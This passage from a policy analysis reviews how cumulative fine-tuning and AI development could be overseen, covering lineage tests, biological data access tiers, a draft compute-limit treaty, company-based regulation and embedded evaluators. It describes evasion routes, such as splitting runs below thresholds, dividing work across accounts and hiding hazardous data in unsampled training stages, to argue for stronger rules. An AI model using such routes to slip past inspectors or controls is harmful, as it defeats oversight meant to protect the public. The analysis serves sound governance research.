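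Their alternative compares answers to individual questions and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. Take two models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is

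(0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71,

on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Regulators could use questions from one hazardous field, which would make narrow changes visible. But this figure falls whether the model gets better or worse, so a low score would only be a reason to run proper capability tests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that simpler measures, such as the amount of data or compute used for fine-tuning, might one day predict its effect on behaviour. They know of no method that guarantees in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

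### Fine-tuning services and open weights

How much fine-tuning can be traced depends heavily on who holds the model's parameters. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The customer can then use the resulting model but usually doesn't receive its parameters. Because the developer necessarily handles the base model, the data, the compute and the customer's account, it has nearly everything a lineage record needs. It can link a customer's successive jobs, add up the training done across them, and test the latest version against the original.

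Checking each uploaded dataset can't replace that test, because even harmless text can restore suppressed knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues found.

Dividing fine-tuning between accounts helps an evader less than dividing work on rented chips does. Someone who fine-tunes one copy of a model in each of three accounts gets three partly trained models and can't merge them without the parameters. They could still train one model on another's answers, and the developer might not recognise those answers if they came from a rival's service.

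Customers and regulators don't automatically learn what the developer knows, and may have only the finished model to examine. Ogawa and colleagues had such cases in mind. Their method could check a model's declared history if the service provides the probabilities the model assigns to given texts, which many services may not do.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no single party sees all the later changes to it. Hugging Face has a record of uploads, but not of what people do with a model on their own machines. If a company fine-tunes a published model four times in private and uploads only the last version, the site will show one step instead of four. The tests above might still reveal the original base, but the three intermediate versions would be unavailable. For open models, comparing the latest version with the original is therefore more realistic than adding up the steps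 between them. If the company never uploads its model or sells access to it, outsiders have nothing to test.

### Keeping track of hazardous data

Since fine-tuning can be cheap and private, some researchers propose controlling the data instead. The most developed proposals concern biology. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, calls on governments, research funders and others to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and to review the restrictions regularly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with its own technical restrictions. The levels sort types of data by how much training a model on them could contribute to a dangerous capability.

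The restrictions would affect about 1 per cent of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal. It also describes how the developers of the Evo and ESM families of biological models left out data such as the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans. This made the models much worse at dangerous tasks but preserved their useful abilities. The result agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues found for language models.

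NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies similar tiers to the tools. Providers would verify users' identities, and the access system would give them a basis for overseeing use. Data custodians could gain a similar basis for oversight by logging who obtained which dataset and when. These logs would be the closest thing to a lineage record for data not yet used in training.

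A cumulative rule would need these logs because data can be more informative in combination. For example, one dataset might list genetic sequences under code numbers, and another might give laboratory measurements under the same code numbers. A model could learn how sequences relate to measurements only if it were trained on both. Assigning a level to each type of data works like a step rule and could miss this. Checking every combination in advance isn't practical, since 50 datasets form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A custodian could instead compare each new request with what the applicant already holds. That would work within one archive, but it would miss data the applicant got from another archive unless the two shared their logs. The logs also wouldn't show whether one recipient had passed a copy to another.

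It is unclear how much these combinations matter in practice, but the case for watching them is stronger where good data is rare. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a US National Academies report, says that well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The sources may therefore be few enough to supervise. Controls will do little about data that is already public, because nobody can recall the copies. They matter most for data that laboratories have not yet produced.

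The main drawback is delay to legitimate research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern while praising the proposal. The concern is fair, because in an outbreak the data on a new pathogen may be most sensitive just when vaccine researchers need it most urgently. Restricting only 1 per cent of data wouldn't prevent this delay if that 1 per cent included data on the new virus. The system would need to be able to approve many researchers within hours. A log would be especially useful then, because custodians would have less time to check each applicant beforehand.

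### Evidence of what a model was trained on

Access logs show who obtained a dataset, but not whether they trained a model on it. The signal that Ogawa and colleagues used to reconstruct model families gives some evidence of such training. For 32 fine-tuned models and seven training sets, they checked whether each model assigned higher probability to each set's examples than the founding model did. Using the actual examples, this check correctly determined whether the model had been trained on the set in 193 of 224 cases.

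Traces of older training survived too. When the data came from an earlier generation, the check identified it in 22 of 24 cases. But when Ogawa and colleagues used similar examples that had not been part of the training, the figure fell to 11 of 24. The method mostly detects familiarity with particular texts, so it can only test for datasets that an investigator already suspects and has a copy of. Even under good conditions, about one answer in seven was wrong, which is too many to accuse a company based on one result. Ogawa and colleagues describe earlier work that combines several such signals over a whole collection, such as a book, which should be more reliable than judging single passages.

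A developer could deposit a cryptographic hash of its training data with a regulator and later prove that it had not altered the data, without handing over the data at the start. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code. Hashes of whole datasets wouldn't reveal overlaps, however, because two datasets that differ by one document have unrelated hashes. The developer would have to hash each document separately, and even then a copy with a small edit wouldn't match the original.

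A hash also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the declared data, or that it used nothing else. To check, an inspector could ask for versions of the model saved throughout training and use the declared data to repeat some of the stages between them. Each result should match the next saved version, apart from small differences that can arise when calculations run on different chips. Repeating every stage would take as much compute as the original training, so the inspector would have to choose a sample. Suppose there are 1,000 stages and the developer secretly added hazardous data in one. An inspector who repeats 50 stages at random has a 5 per cent chance of picking that one. A single stage could be enough to give the model a dangerous capability, since fine-tuning on hazardous material takes so little compute.

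## Should oversight follow the programme, the model or the company?

Repeating parts of a training run, or logging who holds hazardous data, gives an inspector deep access to private work. AI policy researchers disagree about whether any authority should have that access and what it should watch. Some favour following the whole AI programme and stepping in before a model becomes dangerous. Others favour testing each finished model, supervising the large companies, or leaving development mostly alone and preparing society for misuse.

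### Following the programme: a draft treaty

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It sorts training runs by compute:

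| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is a third of the computing power used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the limits low because they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. Treaty proposals generally set lower compute limits than existing laws do, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals.

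For a run in the monitored band, the developer would submit its code and a FLOP estimate, and give officials supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. They would allow only training methods from an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

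These limits work only if the authorities know where the chips are. Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they take about a week to complete 10²² FLOP and two years to complete 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take a very long time to complete a large run.

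The draft treaty is meant to stop gradual progress, but its article on training limits single runs and doesn't state that successive runs on one model count together. A developer could train an old model ten times with 9 × 10²² FLOP each, adding 9 × 10²³ in all, without any run exceeding the cap on further training. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, but a hundred rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would add just as much, and none of them would need approval. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could finish those hundred rounds in less than two years. An inspector might argue that they were all one run, but a rule that adds up all training of a model and its descendants since the treaty began would be safer.

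### The case for acting before the danger is visible

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they wait. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. The largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do AI research well enough to produce a dangerous successor.

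Governments could also lose control as chips spread to more owners and better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can say beforehand where the point of no return lies, so he recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing monitoring equipment and requiring developers to report their models' capabilities.

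That is a good argument for keeping records, which would preserve a choice with little burden, but a much weaker one for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the point of no return is invisible, it could be anywhere, and the same reasoning would support a limit ten times lower. The argument also omits the possibility that a government won't give up the power to approve research once it has it.

### Testing the finished model

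The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal standards body to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to risk. Regulation could then exempt large but harmless models while still covering small but dangerous ones.

The drawback is that tests of a finished model come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from deeper access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

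A law that depends on test results could also discourage testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a developer has a reason not to look for evidence of a dangerous ability if finding it would trigger regulation. Requiring every developer above some size to run the tests would largely solve this, but the law would then need another way to decide which developers must run them.

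### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which developers to oversee by a characteristic of the company, such as its spending. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Supporters of company-based regulation think a single model is the wrong thing to regulate. Suppose a company uses a large model, covered by a compute limit, to invent a better design. It then trains a small model with that design, and the small model invents another. A law based on models would have to specify whether the small models count towards the limit because a covered model helped to create them, and a lineage record that follows parameters might show no connection between them and the large model. A law based on companies can treat all the models as one developer's work.

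Risks can also arise from combinations of models. A company might have one model that acts very capably on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine rarely changes like that after it leaves the factory.

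Under one version of the proposal, companies would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and would disclose big decisions without waiting for the next report. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. This would help catch capabilities that build up slowly, provided that each disclosure compares the latest models with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous report.

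The spending trigger is cumulative only within a calendar year, so a company that spent 900 million dollars a year for five years would spend 4.5 billion without being covered. A company might also split itself into several firms to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat closely connected firms as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

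Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about developers that the law would miss. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, supervising the largest companies would not be enough, and the two admit that they have no very good answer to this.

### Governing use and building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually and remain under human control, much as electricity did. They would focus on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic biology and helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software.

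Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also make society fragile. When many applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in that model can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

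But they do support transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. Barnett wants several of the same things. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government should use what it learns to stop development.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be far cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time. Kapoor and Narayanan weaken their own case by conceding that the US government has done little to build resilience. But the treaty has the same problem, since its drafters say the political will for it doesn't exist either.

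### Early warnings and what follows them

| Approach | Earliest warning | Who holds the record | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the programme | A plan for a training run | An international body and member governments | Refuse or pause the run |
| Test the model | A test result | The developer and its evaluators | Add safeguards or delay release |
| Regulate the company | A regular report or a major decision | The developer and its regulator | Depends on the duties in the law |
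| Govern use | A report of misuse or a near miss | Many agencies and organisations | Repair the weakness and limit the damage |

The treaty would give the earliest warning, but a plan for a training run reveals little about what the model will be able to do. The treaty would also allow the most forceful response. If a state defied it, others could impose sanctions, and Barnett thinks that in extreme cases they might need military force to disrupt its AI development. Justifying force takes much stronger evidence than justifying a second test, and when dangerous programmes are rare, most first alarms will be false.

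Suppose regulators keep a register of 10,000 AI programmes, of which 5 are dangerous. Their alarm catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others:

dangerous and flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

harmless and flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 4.5 per cent of the flagged programmes are dangerous. If the regulators checked every month and each month's errors were independent, they would flag more than 1,100 harmless programmes in a year.

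A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the 105 or so flagged programmes to about 4.5 dangerous ones and 1 harmless one, if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. But if both tests mistake large protein-research models for weapons work, the second will clear few of them.

Watching only large companies also reduces false alarms, because a larger share of their programmes are dangerous. Suppose 2 of the 5 dangerous programmes belong to a group of 20 large developers with one programme each. On average, the same alarm would flag 1.9 dangerous programmes and 0.18 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flagged programmes would be dangerous, but the other three dangerous programmes would go unwatched.

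### Privacy, secrecy and harmless research

The treaty's lower limit of 10²² FLOP would cover even small training runs, since that much compute cost about 7,000 dollars at the price Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024. A university group spending that much on a training run would need written permission from inspectors representing two governments. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology, but researchers in other fields would first have to persuade it that their work was safe.

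Some training data contains medical records or trade secrets. Scher and colleagues would log officials' access to the data and forbid inspectors from removing storage devices from the site. These rules would make copying harder, but a company would still have to show its methods to a rival country's inspectors, who could remember what they had seen.

The treaty would also ban some AI research, and governments would interview researchers to check that they were complying. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that better algorithms would otherwise let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Governments would then have to monitor those computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it worked. In effect, they would restrict the research of thousands of specialists to protect the privacy of everyone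 who owns a computer.

A high spending threshold would spare small laboratories these burdens. Outside tests of a finished model reveal fewer secrets than an inspection of its training, but they may also reveal less about the risk. Resilience measures such as screening biology orders and tracking dangerous materials also reduce privacy somewhat, because they create records of what scientists buy.

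Whoever holds the records could also abuse them. Governments would learn from the treaty's chip register where their rivals' chips are, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in declared facilities, where governments could disable them more easily. They argue that the alternative is worse for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, ten people or fewer might be in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will object that it accepts a definite increase in government power to avoid a speculative danger.

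Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an example of worrying control that already exists. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, the choice in the United States is also between forms of government control. A published limit with a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than a veto that nobody has to explain.

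### The 2026 debate on pacing

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier companies called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", beginning with embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees have. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same month, recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

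GovAI would begin with at least three subjects: how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. That list doesn't include the growth of capability across many small updates, although embedded evaluators could measure it without waiting for a release.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator who finds that many small advances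 have added up to a large one can't do much if the company is free to continue anyway.

Pacing also requires a measure of pace. OpenAI published figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that these could help, as Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = e^loss,

where the loss is the average error per token. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7, as if the model were choosing among fewer equally likely tokens. Like Anthropic's old estimates of effective compute, perplexity reflects compute, data and better algorithms together. But it describes models before post-training and would miss most gains from reinforcement learning. Comparing companies would also require a common set of texts and a correction for the different ways their models divide text into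 tokens.

Another possible trigger is the point at which AI can do most AI research. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, a METR report on how much AI is speeding up this research led many people to expect faster progress. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI rapidly improving itself in 2027. Mowshowitz considers that a real possibility but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much.

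A threshold for automated research would be hard to set, because equal increases in the share of work done by AI don't speed up research equally. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. Raising the share from 10 to 20 per cent increases the speed only from 1.1 to 1.25 times the original, but raising it from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the speed, from 5 to 10 times. A reviewer who judged each increase by its size would treat the two alike. Real research has other delays, such as waiting for experiments to run, so the gains would be smaller. Barnett adds that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

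The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls and outside audits but isn't legally enforceable. Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

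That resistance may be weakening. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has outlined what AI legislation should contain, and notes in *AI #196* that senators have called for action. In early December 2026, though, a binding federal limit on accumulated training was still only an idea.

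### Which disagreements are about facts?

Researchers could settle some of the dispute by studying how often dangerous abilities appear between tests, how well monitors detect hidden training, and whether defenders or attackers gain more from AI in a particular field. The answers may differ between fields, so resilience could be enough against cyberattacks but not against biological weapons.

People who agree that the leading AI developers are only months ahead can still disagree about policy. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier, and conclude that restricting the leaders achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and conclude instead that the restrictions must be global.

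They also disagree about what counts as a good reason to act. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such figures as a basis for policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Further research might eventually provide such a model, but governments have to decide before then.

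Other differences are about values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of a treaty think the risk of everyone dying outweighs that principle. Two people could accept every number in the example of the 10,000 programmes and still disagree about whether regulators should investigate a hundred harmless ones to find nearly all of the five dangerous ones.
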